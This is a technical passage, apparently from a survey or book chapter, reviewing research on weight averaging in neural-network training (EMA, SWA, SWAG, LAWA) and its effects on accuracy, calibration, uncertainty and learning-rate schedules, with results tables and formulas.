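Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, tested EMA without the other techniques that usually accompany it. They trained image classifiers with momentum SGD and a cosine learning rate schedule, for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and for 150 on Tiny-ImageNet. During each run they kept five EMAs of the weights with different decay rates, none of which affected training. The slowest had a mean age of about 8,000 steps, or 20 epochs on CIFAR.

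They held out a fifth of the training images to choose the learning rate and the epoch at which to stop the EMA, so the baseline was properly tuned. The same initial learning rate suited both the baseline and the EMA. They tried stopping the EMA where held-out accuracy was highest and where held-out loss was lowest, and recomputed the batch-normalisation statistics in both cases. For the accuracy results, they then retrained on all the training images.

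With the accuracy-based stopping point, EMA was 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points more accurate than SGD in all five combinations of network and dataset, and about as accurate as SWA. For example, a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 reached 81.07% with SGD, 82.72% with EMA and 82.71% with SWA. The test loss improved more than we would expect from the accuracy gains. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, the loss fell from 1.77 to 1.13 while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, so most of the improvement must come from better probabilities.

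The table shows the ECE of networks trained on 80% of the images, before and after temperature scaling.

| Network and data | SGD | EMA, best accuracy | EMA, lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.118 → 0.047 | 0.110 → 0.044 | 0.095 → 0.031 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.206 → 0.122 | 0.145 → 0.046 | 0.081 → 0.036 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.064 → 0.056 | 0.084 → 0.030 | 0.062 → 0.034 |
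| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.036 → 0.020 | 0.027 → 0.014 | 0.020 → 0.010 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.126 → 0.034 | 0.107 → 0.033 | 0.089 → 0.036 |

Morales-Brotons and colleagues base their conclusion on the first and last columns, where EMA is better calibrated in every row before scaling and in four of five after it. That comparison favours EMA because they stopped EMA, but not SGD, at its lowest loss, and a low loss depends partly on good calibration. In the middle column, which is a fairer test, EMA still has the lower ECE in every row after scaling, but the difference is large only for VGG-16 and the Wide ResNet.

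They suggest that EMA improves calibration by combining diverse solutions. I think timing is a more likely explanation, if only because EMA produces a single network, which makes a single prediction.

The EMA's best stopping points came between 40% and 75% of the way through the run, while the learning rate was still fairly high and the network had not yet fitted its hardest training examples. Stopping plain SGD there would reduce accuracy because of noise. Averaging removes the noise, so training can stop before the network becomes as overconfident.

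The results for SWA are also mixed. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) compared SWA with SGD on eight combinations of network and dataset. SWA had lower NLL in all eight but higher ECE in two. Its ECE was 0.068 against SGD's 0.048 for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, and 0.061 against 0.048 for a ResNet-152 on ImageNet.

EMA had a clearer effect on how often separate training runs agree. Two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 with different random seeds chose different classes for 18.8% of test images, while their EMAs differed on 11.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, disagreement fell from 29.4% to 15.3%. This helps anyone who regularly replaces a deployed model and wants its answers to stay consistent. It also means an ensemble of EMA networks has less disagreement to benefit from.

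EMA improved accuracy most when many of the training labels were wrong. CIFAR-100N is a version of CIFAR-100 in which human annotators mislabelled about 40% of the training images. A ResNet-34 trained on it with SGD scored 55.5% on correctly labelled test images, and the EMA of its weights scored 65.2%. On the equivalent version of CIFAR-10, EMA raised accuracy from 78.1% to 86.7%. The best specialised methods scored 71.1% on CIFAR-100N and 92.7% on the CIFAR-10 version, but many of them train two networks and correct the labels during training.

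EMA helped because it learned the general patterns before it memorised the wrong labels. When the EMA got 90% of the correctly labelled training images right, it had memorised 28.8% of the wrong labels, compared with 68.2% for SGD at the same point. The advantage disappeared as the learning rate fell, and the EMA ended up no better than SGD. In a separate test, holding the learning rate constant after the best epoch prevented the decline, so the lower learning rate caused it, not the extra training.

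Temperature scaling can also worsen calibration when labels are noisy. On CIFAR-100N, the EMA's ECE rose from 0.032 to 0.098 after scaling. The held-out images used to fit the temperature presumably had noisy labels too, so scaling lowered the network's confidence too much for the correctly labelled test set.

### Sampling networks with SWAG

SWA keeps only the average of the late iterates. Maddox and colleagues introduced SWA-Gaussian (SWAG), which also records how the iterates vary and uses that variation to generate new networks.

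1. Train the network normally, then continue at a fairly high constant learning rate, as in SWA.
2. After each epoch, update two running means for every weight: the mean of its values, $\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}}$, and the mean of their squares, $\overline{\theta^2}$.
3. Store the difference between the current weights and the running mean. Keep the last $K = 20$ of these differences as the columns of a matrix $\hat D$.
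4. At the end, compute the variance of each weight separately, $\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}} = \mathrm{diag}(\overline{\theta^2} - \theta_{\mathrm{SWA}}^2)$.
5. Draw a new network:

$$\tilde\theta = \theta_{\mathrm{SWA}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}}^{1/2} z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat D z_2.$$

6. Recompute the batch-normalisation statistics for that network. Repeat steps 5 and 6 to get 30 networks, and average their predicted probabilities.

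Here $z_1$ contains one standard normal random number per weight and $z_2$ contains only 20. The resulting distribution is a Gaussian with mean $\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}}$ and covariance

$$\frac12\left(\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}} + \frac{1}{K-1}\hat D\hat D^\top\right).$$

The factor of one half is needed because both terms contain the variance of the weights, so their sum would count it twice. For a million weights, a full covariance matrix would have a trillion entries, while SWAG stores the equivalent of 22 networks, or 22 million numbers.

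The matrix $\hat D$ records which weights move together. In the toy network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and $w_2$, suppose training alternates between $(1.1, 0.9)$ and $(0.9, 1.1)$. Both give an output of 0.99 where the right answer is 1. The separate variances don't show that one weight rises when the other falls. If we sampled each weight independently, we would get $(1.1, 1.1)$ just as often, with an output of 1.21.

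The next table gives NLL followed by ECE. Its fourth column shows SWA after temperature scaling.

| Data and network | SGD | SWA | SWA, scaled | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 1.731, 0.187 | 1.278, 0.151 | 1.039, 0.029 | 0.948, 0.040 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 0.947, 0.101 | 0.737, 0.070 | 0.677, 0.018 | 0.660, 0.059 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.796, 0.048 | 0.668, 0.068 | 0.613, 0.022 | 0.608, 0.011 |
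| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 0.909, 0.055 | 0.866, 0.051 | 0.836, 0.019 | 0.830, 0.020 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.872, 0.048 | 0.868, 0.061 | 0.823, 0.018 | 0.821, 0.028 |

SWAG has the lowest NLL in every row, with about the same accuracy as SWA. But temperature scaling alone achieves 73–96% of SWAG's NLL improvement over SWA, and it gives a lower ECE than SWAG in four of the five rows. Unlike SWAG, it needs a held-out set, but it takes one forward pass per prediction instead of 30. The case for using SWAG on images like the training data is therefore weak.

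SWAG also helped small language models. A recurrent network had a test perplexity of 64.1 with SWAG on the WikiText-2 collection of articles, lower than the 65.0 it had with SWA.

Maddox and colleagues also compared SWAG with deep ensembles, using ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100. An ensemble of three independently trained SGD networks had an NLL of 0.692, and an ensemble of five had 0.648. A single SWAG run had an NLL of 0.660, close to that of the five-network ensemble, with about a fifth of the training. However, the three-network ensemble was more accurate than SWAG (82.1% against 79.9%), so its worse NLL must reflect poor calibration, which temperature scaling could have improved.

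Since SWAG needs only one run, it can be repeated from different random starts. Three SWAG models together reached an NLL of 0.618. Wilson and Izmailov named this combination MultiSWAG in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020). Its distribution is an equal mixture of $K$ Gaussians,

$$q(\theta) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal N(\theta;\,\hat\theta_k,\,\hat\Sigma_k),$$

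each centred in a different basin. Training takes no longer than for a deep ensemble with the same number of runs, but each run supplies many networks instead of one.

### Do late iterates resemble a Bayesian posterior?

SWAG has a more ambitious justification than noise reduction. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior is the probability distribution over weights after seeing the data. With $N$ training examples, an average NLL of $L(\theta)$ and a prior distribution $p(\theta)$, it is

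$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal D) \propto p(\theta)\,e^{-N L(\theta)}.$$

The Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighting each by its probability given the training data (the posterior). If the weights reached late in training were samples from the posterior, SWAG would approximate that average.

For one weight in a bowl of curvature $h$, with a prior too broad to matter, the posterior variance is $1/(Nh)$. The stationary variance of SGD with batch size $S$ is about $\eta s^2/(2hS)$, where $s^2$ is the noise variance for a single example. The two are equal when

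$$\eta = \frac{2S}{N s^2}.$$

This is the simplest case of the learning rate that Mandt and colleagues derived. When Maddox and colleagues computed the many-weight version for real networks, they got 1 or more, whereas people normally use 0.01 to 0.1. According to the theory, iterates at normal learning rates are therefore much too tightly clustered. But the derivation requires all the curvatures to be positive, and in a trained ResNet-164 they ranged from −272 to 3,580.

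The shape of the distribution is uncertain too. The posterior is wider in shallow directions, but the cloud that Kunin and colleagues observed was equally wide in both directions they plotted. Maddox and colleagues found a better match in the directions where their iterates varied most, with a wider spread where the low-loss region was wider. Kunin and colleagues had looked at some of the steepest directions, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Twenty stored differences can describe only a tiny part of weight space, and SWAG probably underestimates the spread elsewhere.

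A direct test requires samples from the posterior itself. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) obtained them with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC simulates a particle sliding over the loss surface and corrects simulation errors with an accept-or-reject step. Given enough time, its samples follow the exact posterior. Each sample of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 took about 70,000 gradients over the full training set, and the whole experiment took as much computation as 60 million epochs of SGD.

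The HMC predictions were used as a reference for methods that need less compute. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method chooses the same class as HMC. Total variation measures the distance between the method's predicted probabilities and HMC's, and is zero if they are identical.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
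| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| SGD with added noise | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Added noise, momentum and cyclical rate | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| One HMC run against two others | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |

The methods with added noise also collect their networks along a training run, but the noise is designed to make them sample from the posterior. Ordinary SWAG adds no such noise, and it is missing from this comparison because Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues included it only in tests on small regression datasets, where HMC generally did as well or better.

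Their plots of the posterior are evidence that it is not a single Gaussian. Three samples from one HMC run appeared to lie in separate low-loss regions on the plane through them, but these regions were probably connected through other dimensions, because HMC is very unlikely to jump between isolated regions. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, a standard diagnostic showed little difference between using one HMC run and combining several. A connected region can therefore contain very different networks, even if the late iterates of SGD explore only a small part of it.

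### What a single-run ensemble is worth

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, measured each ensemble by the number of independently trained networks that would do equally well. They first fit the best temperature for each method, then compute its log-likelihood, which is the NLL with the sign reversed. To do this without a separate held-out set, they split the test set in half, fit the temperature on one half and score the other, and average over repeated splits. If $\mathrm{CLL}_m(k)$ is the resulting score of method $m$ with $k$ networks, its deep ensemble equivalent is

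$$\mathrm{DEE}_m(k) = \min\{\,l \ge 1 : \mathrm{CLL}_{\mathrm{DE}}(l) \ge \mathrm{CLL}_m(k)\,\},$$

where $\mathrm{CLL}_{\mathrm{DE}}(l)$ is the score of a deep ensemble of $l$ networks.

The temperature can change which method ranks first. On ImageNet, Ashukha and colleagues gave each member of a deep ensemble a different random crop of the image, which raised accuracy but worsened the log-likelihood. Once they rescaled the probabilities, the ensemble with random crops was better on both measures. On CIFAR-100, deep ensembles of VGG-16 and Wide ResNet ranked first only after scaling. ECE is not a safe substitute for log-likelihood after scaling, because its estimation error differs from model to model.

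An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities is never more confident, on average, than they are, because the highest value in an average of several lists of probabilities can't exceed the average of their highest values. This helps when the members are overconfident. But if each member is perfectly calibrated at 80% accuracy and the ensemble reaches 82%, its mean confidence is still at most 80%, so it is underconfident. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) cites Wu and Gales's 2021 finding that calibrating members individually can make the ensemble underconfident. Ensembles therefore need their own temperature, with one shared value fitted to the combined prediction instead of a separate one fitted to each member.

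Ashukha and colleagues found that most methods needed dozens of networks to match a deep ensemble of only a few. Snapshot ensembles came closest. Their value rose almost in proportion to the number of snapshots on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but soon levelled off on ImageNet. FGE and SWAG did worse, which is consistent with their staying in one basin, but they still clearly beat methods that add noise around a single trained network.

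The ranking changes when the methods are compared by how much training they need. Each snapshot took 40 epochs to train, while an independent CIFAR network took 300 or 400. On average, snapshot ensembles, FGE and a related method with added noise needed two to five times fewer training epochs than deep ensembles to reach the same quality. But they needed many more networks at prediction time, and up to 25 times the computation. Poorly chosen learning rates or cycle lengths could eliminate the reduction in training.

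The measure also depends on how good the independent networks are. About 70 snapshots of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 scored as equivalent to 100 independent networks, which Ashukha and colleagues take as a sign that the independent networks needed longer training. On ImageNet, averaging a single network's predictions over many random crops worked nearly as well as a deep ensemble using the same number of forward passes, and it required no extra training.

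### Data unlike the training set

A temperature fitted to familiar images may be wrong for unfamiliar ones. Maddox and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on STL-10, a dataset with mostly the same classes but different photographs. For ResNet-164, the ECE was 0.176 with SGD and 0.174 with SWA. Temperature scaling lowered SWA's ECE only to 0.165, while SWAG reached 0.111. VGG-16 and the Wide ResNet showed the same pattern. Accuracy was about the same for all the methods, which makes this SWAG's best result.

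Even so, an ECE of 0.111 is poor. Part of that error is unavoidable, because STL-10 includes monkeys, a class CIFAR-10 doesn't have, and every monkey image counts as a mistake.

Another test used a Wide ResNet trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and measured how differently it spread its probabilities on images from the other five. A larger difference makes unfamiliar images easier to detect. SWAG scored 3.31 and SGD 3.14, but SWA scored only 1.68. Averaging the weights had made this network more accurate in its usual setting, but it made unfamiliar images harder to detect.

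Using networks from several basins should help on unfamiliar images, because networks that agree on familiar images may still disagree on strange ones. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* argues that exploring a new basin adds more than exploring the same one further, and reports that MultiSWAG clearly beat deep ensembles on heavily corrupted images. Gillis and Trappenberg class MultiSWAG and snapshot ensembles as methods that reach several basins, and SWAG as one that does not.

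A closer match to the posterior does not guarantee the same benefit. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. HMC's accuracy fell to 70.9%, about the same as a single SGD network's 71.0%, while the deep ensemble reached 77.0% and SGD with added noise reached 78.8%. HMC was better at recognising when images came from other datasets. Using confidence alone to tell CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, it ranked a random pair correctly 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the deep ensemble. A detector built for the purpose managed 99%.

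## On which tasks does averaging improve accuracy, and by how much?

The 2018 tests of SWA covered image classifiers trained with SGD, and a gain of one percentage point on CIFAR-100 is weak evidence that averaging helps with translation or speech recognition. Later studies compared networks with and without averaging on a much wider range of tasks. Averaging usually gets a network to a given score sooner, but its effect on the final score ranges from clearly useful to slightly harmful.

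### Seven tasks with a tuned baseline

Ajroldi and colleagues used AlgoPerf, a benchmark for comparing training algorithms. Each task fixes a dataset, a network and a target score on held-out data. The targets are hard to reach because the benchmark's designers set them by heavily tuning four optimisers.

The baseline was NadamW, a version of the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Ajroldi and colleagues took the best known settings for each task, with a cosine schedule, and added LAWA or EMA. They tuned the averaging but not the learning rate or weight decay. The averages did not affect training, so they could usually save checkpoints from one run and average them afterwards.

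In the preprint, the averaged networks reached the targets in 78% of the steps that NadamW needed, on average over seven tasks. Training the whole benchmark to its targets would take an estimated 636 GPU-hours without averaging, 548 with LAWA and 540 with EMA, a saving of about 15%. Ajroldi and colleagues report smaller savings in the published conference version, with 82% of the steps and 12% fewer GPU-hours. The saving in GPU-hours is probably lower than the saving in steps because the average over tasks counts every task equally, while the largest tasks account for most of the computing time.

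The next table shows the best scores within a fixed number of steps, from the conference version.

| Task and network | Measure | NadamW | LAWA | EMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, Conformer | Word error rate, lower is better | 8.849% | 8.845% | 8.841% |
| Speech, DeepSpeech | Word error rate, lower is better | 11.89% | 11.61% | 11.74% |
| Advert clicks, DLRM | Loss, lower is better | 0.1235 | 0.1235 | 0.1235 |
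| Graph data, graph network | Mean average precision | 0.301 | 0.313 | 0.309 |
| MRI scans, U-Net | Similarity to the true image | 0.7269 | 0.7271 | 0.7271 |
| Translation, transformer | BLEU (overlap with human translations) | 31.16 | 31.43 | 31.46 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | Accuracy | 79.05% | 79.11% | 79.23% |

Averaging never made the score worse, but only the gains on the translation and graph tasks clearly exceed the variation between the three runs. The ImageNet figures come from a single run.

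### Reaching a target sooner

Averaging can speed up training without producing a better final network. Suppose a run lasts 100,000 steps, and the ordinary network reaches the target at step 90,000 while the averaged one reaches it at step 74,000. Someone who knows the target in advance can stop there and save 16,000 steps. If training continues for all 100,000 steps, averaging saves nothing, and the two networks may end up equally good. Averaging removes a lot of noise in the middle of the run, when the learning rate is still high, but by the end the decaying rate has removed most of it anyway.

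In the original LAWA experiments, Kaddour trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs with a cosine schedule. The average of recent checkpoints reached 66% accuracy about 40 epochs before SGD did, which saved 68 GPU-hours, or about 17 hours on a machine with four GPUs. The lead then shrank, and the average reached the highest accuracy, around 76%, only slightly before SGD did.

Averaging did improve the final network in Kaddour's other large experiment. That experiment trained RoBERTa-Base, a relative of the BERT language model, to fill in missing words in WikiText-103. LAWA matched Adam's best validation loss about 45 epochs sooner in a 200-epoch run, saving 30 GPU-hours, and finished with a noticeably lower loss.

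Ajroldi and colleagues also trained a small language model with 124 million weights. Without averaging, the model needed roughly 3,200 steps to reach a target loss. Averaging reduced that by about 30% but hardly changed the final perplexity.

Morales-Brotons and colleagues tried to preserve the accuracy gain from averaging by regularly replacing SGD's weights with the EMA and continuing training from there. They found no benefit, because the noise quickly returned. It also returns quickly in the one-weight bowl. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, a weight placed exactly at the minimum regains 88% of its usual variance within ten steps.

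Averaging doesn't make up for bad tuning. When Ajroldi and colleagues set the learning rate too high or too low for NadamW to reach its target, the averaged weights didn't reach it either.

Early in training, an average's lag behind the latest weights can outweigh the reduction in noise. Kaddour's early averages performed worse than the latest weights. Block and Zhang found that an ordinary EMA initially slowed the fine-tuning of a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but finished with a lower test loss than training without averaging. They suggest the lag may have acted as a form of early stopping, which can reduce overfitting.

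### SWA compared with sharpness-aware minimisation

Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, tested SWA on 42 combinations of task and network. They compared it with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which searches for flat minima directly by minimising the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

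Each step of SAM moves the weights a distance $\rho$ uphill along the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Each step computes two gradients, so SAM needs about twice as much computation as SGD. SAM favours flat minima because the highest nearby loss is lower where the curvature is smaller.

Kaddour and colleagues used held-out data to choose $\rho$ and the point at which SWA began averaging, and ran each experiment at least three times. The table shows some of their results. Scores are percentages, but the measure differs between tasks. The last column shows the effect of averaging SAM's checkpoints.

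| Task | Network | Baseline | SWA | SAM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 80.93 | +1.62 | +1.82 | +2.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer | 92.77 | −0.12 | +0.19 | +0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 96.78 | −0.05 | +0.34 | +0.25 |
| TriviaQA, questions | FiD | 67.74 | +0.40 | +0.89 | +0.92 |
| Natural Questions | FiD | 49.35 | −0.20 | +0.33 | +0.48 |
| SST, sentiment | RoBERTa | 94.95 | −0.30 | −0.23 | +0.19 |
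| Molpcba, molecules | DeeperGCN | 25.65 | +1.90 | −0.13 | +1.34 |
| Citation2, citation links | GraphSAGE | 81.95 | +1.15 | −0.31 | +0.86 |
| Citation2, citation links | GCN | 79.52 | −0.05 | +1.32 | +1.50 |
| Proteins, protein functions | GraphSAGE | 77.79 | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.11 |

SWA's effects ranged from −0.30 to +1.90 points across 42 combinations. It did best on graph tasks, where it raised the score in 10 of 12 cases, while SAM raised it in five. On the ten language tasks, SWA lowered the score four times and never raised it by more than 0.40 points. The type of network also mattered. On Citation2, changing the type of graph network reversed which of the two methods, SWA or SAM, helped.

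Kaddour and colleagues conclude that SWA doesn't work well with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. I'm not convinced that the architecture is the reason. All the transformers in their comparison started from pre-trained weights, so the experiments tested averaging during fine-tuning. In AlgoPerf, a translation transformer had one of the clearest gains. Their SWA runs also averaged checkpoints from the last 10% to 50% of training, while the AlgoPerf averages usually covered much less. Pre-training can't be the whole explanation, though, because SWA improved a pre-trained MLP-Mixer, an image classifier that isn't a transformer, by 0.45 points on CIFAR-100.

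Averaging can improve a network's score without making the minimum flatter, at least as measured by the largest curvature, which complicates the case that flatness explains the gains. For a graph network that summarises Python code, SWA raised the score from 15.73 to 16.56 while the largest curvature barely changed, from 16.65 to 16.79. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, SWA reduced the largest curvature from 673 to 265.

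Where SWA failed, the weights with the lowest training loss often did not have the lowest test loss. On QNLI, a test of whether a passage answers a question, SWA had a lower training loss than Adam but a higher test loss. On the protein task, Kaddour and colleagues measured both losses along the line between the Adam and SWA solutions, and the point with the lowest training loss was far from the point with the lowest test loss.

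### The learning rate at the end of training

Ajroldi and colleagues trained the Conformer with three cosine schedules, which ended at the peak learning rate, at half of it, or at zero. Averaging improved the final network substantially in the first two cases but added little when the rate fell to zero. *Practical Guidelines for Model Merging in LLMs Pre-Training* (2026) reports that the gains for language models also shrink sharply once the rate starts to fall. In *SwaFlow* (2026), an EMA cut the loss on held-out text from 1.006 to 0.968 for a language model with 3 billion weights, trained without ever lowering the learning rate.

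The gain from averaging is measured here against the latest weights, which are especially noisy when the learning rate is high. A large gain at a high rate therefore doesn't mean that the average is better than a network trained with learning-rate decay.

Studies disagree about whether higher learning rates make averaging more useful, partly because they changed the rate at different points in training. Izmailov and colleagues kept the rate high until the end, and their averages generally improved faster at higher rates. Sanyal and colleagues, who looked particularly at averages from early in language-model pretraining, reported in 2023 that higher rates increased the benefit. Ajroldi and colleagues varied the peak rate but ended every run with the rate at zero, which left little noise. They found slightly larger time savings at high rates on the graph task, no such pattern on the advert-click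 task, and no consistent benefit to final scores.

Kaddour and colleagues found that a high final learning rate could hurt accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs and held the rate at 0.05 for the last 50, which made SWA 0.66 points worse than leaving the cosine schedule alone. The cosine schedule had lowered the rate to about 0.015 by epoch 150, so raising it to 0.05 more than tripled it. The network then had only 50 epochs to recover, and the average included all of them.

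### Noise, batch size and the optimiser

Averaging should help most when the gradients are noisy. The large accuracy gains from EMA on wrongly labelled images fit this, although resistance to memorising the labels also contributed. Data augmentation is another source of noise. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, SWA added 0.13 percentage points with ordinary crops and flips, and 3.03 with AutoAugment, which applies stronger random distortions. But AutoAugment also reduced accuracy without SWA from 76.40% to 67.59%, so the larger gain may partly reflect a poorly trained baseline.

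There is less direct evidence on batch size because Ajroldi and colleagues kept the baseline's setting and varied the averaging instead. In the bowl model, doubling the batch size halves the noise variance, and so halves the excess loss that averaging can remove. In practice, larger batches often come with a higher learning rate, which can cancel this reduction.

The choice of optimiser affects the size of the gain, but averaging helped with all the ones below.

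| Task and network | Optimiser | Baseline | Gain from SWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | SGD | 76.14% | +1.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | AdamW | 72.14% | +0.57 |
| Python code, graph network | Adam | 15.73% | +0.83 |
| Python code, graph network | RMSprop | 15.30% | +0.67 |

Kaddour and colleagues mostly ran each version once. They changed only the optimiser in each pair, so AdamW and RMSprop used learning rates chosen for the optimisers they were compared with. Ajroldi and colleagues provide a stronger test with Distributed Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together. Distributed Shampoo had the best score in the first AlgoPerf competition, and averaging still helped it reach the targets sooner for translation, ImageNet and MRI scans.

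### Image generation

EMA is standard in image generation, where most systems are diffusion models. These models learn to remove noise from pictures, then generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Each training example combines a random picture with noise of a random strength, so the gradients are very noisy. Small errors in the network can also grow over the many steps of generation.

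The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, *Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* (2026) reports an FID of 3.03 with the latest weights and 2.88 with an EMA. In *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026), Hu, Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate a hundredfold, starting from five different points in the training of a model with 675 million weights. An EMA still improved FID each time, in one case from 9.49 to 9.12.

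The length of the average has a large effect, but testing many lengths used to require many training runs. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models*, found a way to choose it after training. Instead of using exponential weights, they weight each iterate by a power of its step number,

$$\bar\theta_n = \frac{1^\gamma\,\theta_1 + 2^\gamma\,\theta_2 + \dots + n^\gamma\,\theta_n}{1^\gamma + 2^\gamma + \dots + n^\gamma},$$

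where a larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on recent iterates. The random starting weights get no weight at all, and the average automatically covers more steps as training continues. During training, they keep two averages with different values of $\gamma$ and save both every 4,096 steps. Afterwards, they combine the saved averages to approximate an average of any other length.

The length of an average can be expressed as the standard deviation of the iterates' ages divided by the training time. For a model with 280 million weights trained on ImageNet, the best length was 13%. This corresponds to a mean age of about 15% of the run, or 159,000 of its roughly one million steps.

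Karras and colleagues then changed when the learning rate began to fall. FID stayed within 10% of its best value over a wide range of schedules when they chose the best EMA length for each one, but rose by as much as 72% when they kept the length at 13%. Comparing learning rates with a fixed EMA length can therefore favour the rate that suits that length.

The best averages were shorter at higher learning rates, which fits the trade-off between noise and lag. In the bowl model, the learning rate doesn't affect the noise left in a long average, but larger steps can make the network improve faster, which increases the lag.

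The best length also depends on the measure of quality. When Karras and colleagues replaced the image features used in FID with those of DINOv2, which match human preferences better, the best length rose from 13% to 19%. With guidance, which pushes images more strongly towards the requested class, the best length was 2% by FID and 14% by the DINOv2 measure.

### How long should the average be?

On AlgoPerf, a window of about 1% of training worked best, although a wide range of windows worked well on many tasks. If the checkpoints in that window are weighted equally, their mean age is 0.5% of the run, about a thirtieth of the mean age in the best image-generation average. One likely reason the AlgoPerf window is shorter is that Ajroldi and colleagues chose it for reaching a target quickly, while the network was still improving and including old weights did more harm. Another is that the image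 model's learning rate never fell to zero. With the best schedule, it ended at about a quarter of its peak, which left more noise for a long average to remove.

Averaging over too many checkpoints can give a worse model than not averaging at all. Kaddour's LAWA results got worse when the average included more than 16 checkpoints, taken one per epoch. In *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (2026), an EMA over late checkpoints slightly improved a language model, by 0.0011 bits per byte of text, but a long SWA-style average was 0.0008 bits per byte worse than the final weights.

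An EMA's $\beta$ is easy to misread because the length of the average also depends on how often it is updated. With $\beta = 0.9$, the mean age of the averaged weights is 9 steps if the EMA is updated at every step, but 1,152 steps if it is updated every 128 steps. Ajroldi and colleagues found that 0.9 was too low for their small language model when they updated the EMA at every step. With better settings, EMA matched LAWA.

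Long averages can also fail because of batch normalisation rather than lag. Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that their slowest EMAs failed on CIFAR-100 when they averaged the stored batch-normalisation statistics along with the weights. Recomputing the statistics from the training data restored full accuracy, and long averages then tended to do best.

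## Can averaging replace lowering the learning rate?

Averaging helps little once the learning rate has fallen to zero, which suggests that averaging and learning-rate decay do much the same thing. If so, developers could skip the decay and average checkpoints instead. A run at a constant learning rate can continue as long as there is new data, and averaging its latest checkpoints gives a usable network at any point. With decay, developers must choose when to begin it, and if they later want to train for longer, they must return to a checkpoint from before it began.

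### The schedule inside an average

Suppose training starts at weights $\theta_0$ and makes five updates, $u_1$ to $u_5$, where an update is the whole change to the weights at one step. The first new iterate is $\theta_0 + u_1$, the second is $\theta_0 + u_1 + u_2$, and so on. The first update is part of all five iterates, the second is part of four, and the fifth is part of only one. The equal average of the five iterates is therefore

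$$\bar\theta = \theta_0 + u_1 + 0.8\,u_2 + 0.6\,u_3 + 0.4\,u_4 + 0.2\,u_5.$$

These multipliers match those of a learning rate that falls linearly. In *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate*, Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues (2023) worked out the learning rate schedule that matches each of three kinds of average.

| Average | How much each update counts |
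|---|---|
| Equal average of the last $k$ iterates | Falls in a straight line from 1 to $1/k$ |
| Mean of two iterates $k$ steps apart | One half for each of the $k$ updates between them |
| EMA with decay $\beta$ | $1-\beta^{d+1}$ for an update that is $d$ steps old |

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, run the calculation backwards. They choose a decay first and then find the average that imitates it. If update $j$ should count $w_j$, and these multipliers never rise, checkpoint $j$ needs a share of

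$$c_j = w_j - w_{j+1}, \qquad c_k = w_k,$$

and the starting checkpoint gets whatever is left over.

*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024) presents a decay shape that works well in practice. It multiplies the learning rate by $1-\sqrt{x}$ after a fraction $x$ of the cooldown, so the rate drops quickly at first and then more slowly. Over five updates, the multipliers are 1, 0.55, 0.37, 0.23 and 0.11. The matching average gives the five checkpoints, from oldest to newest, shares of 44.7%, 18.5%, 14.2%, 12.0% and 10.6%. An EMA instead corresponds to a decay in which the rate stays high for longer and drops steeply at the end.

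### Same multipliers, different updates

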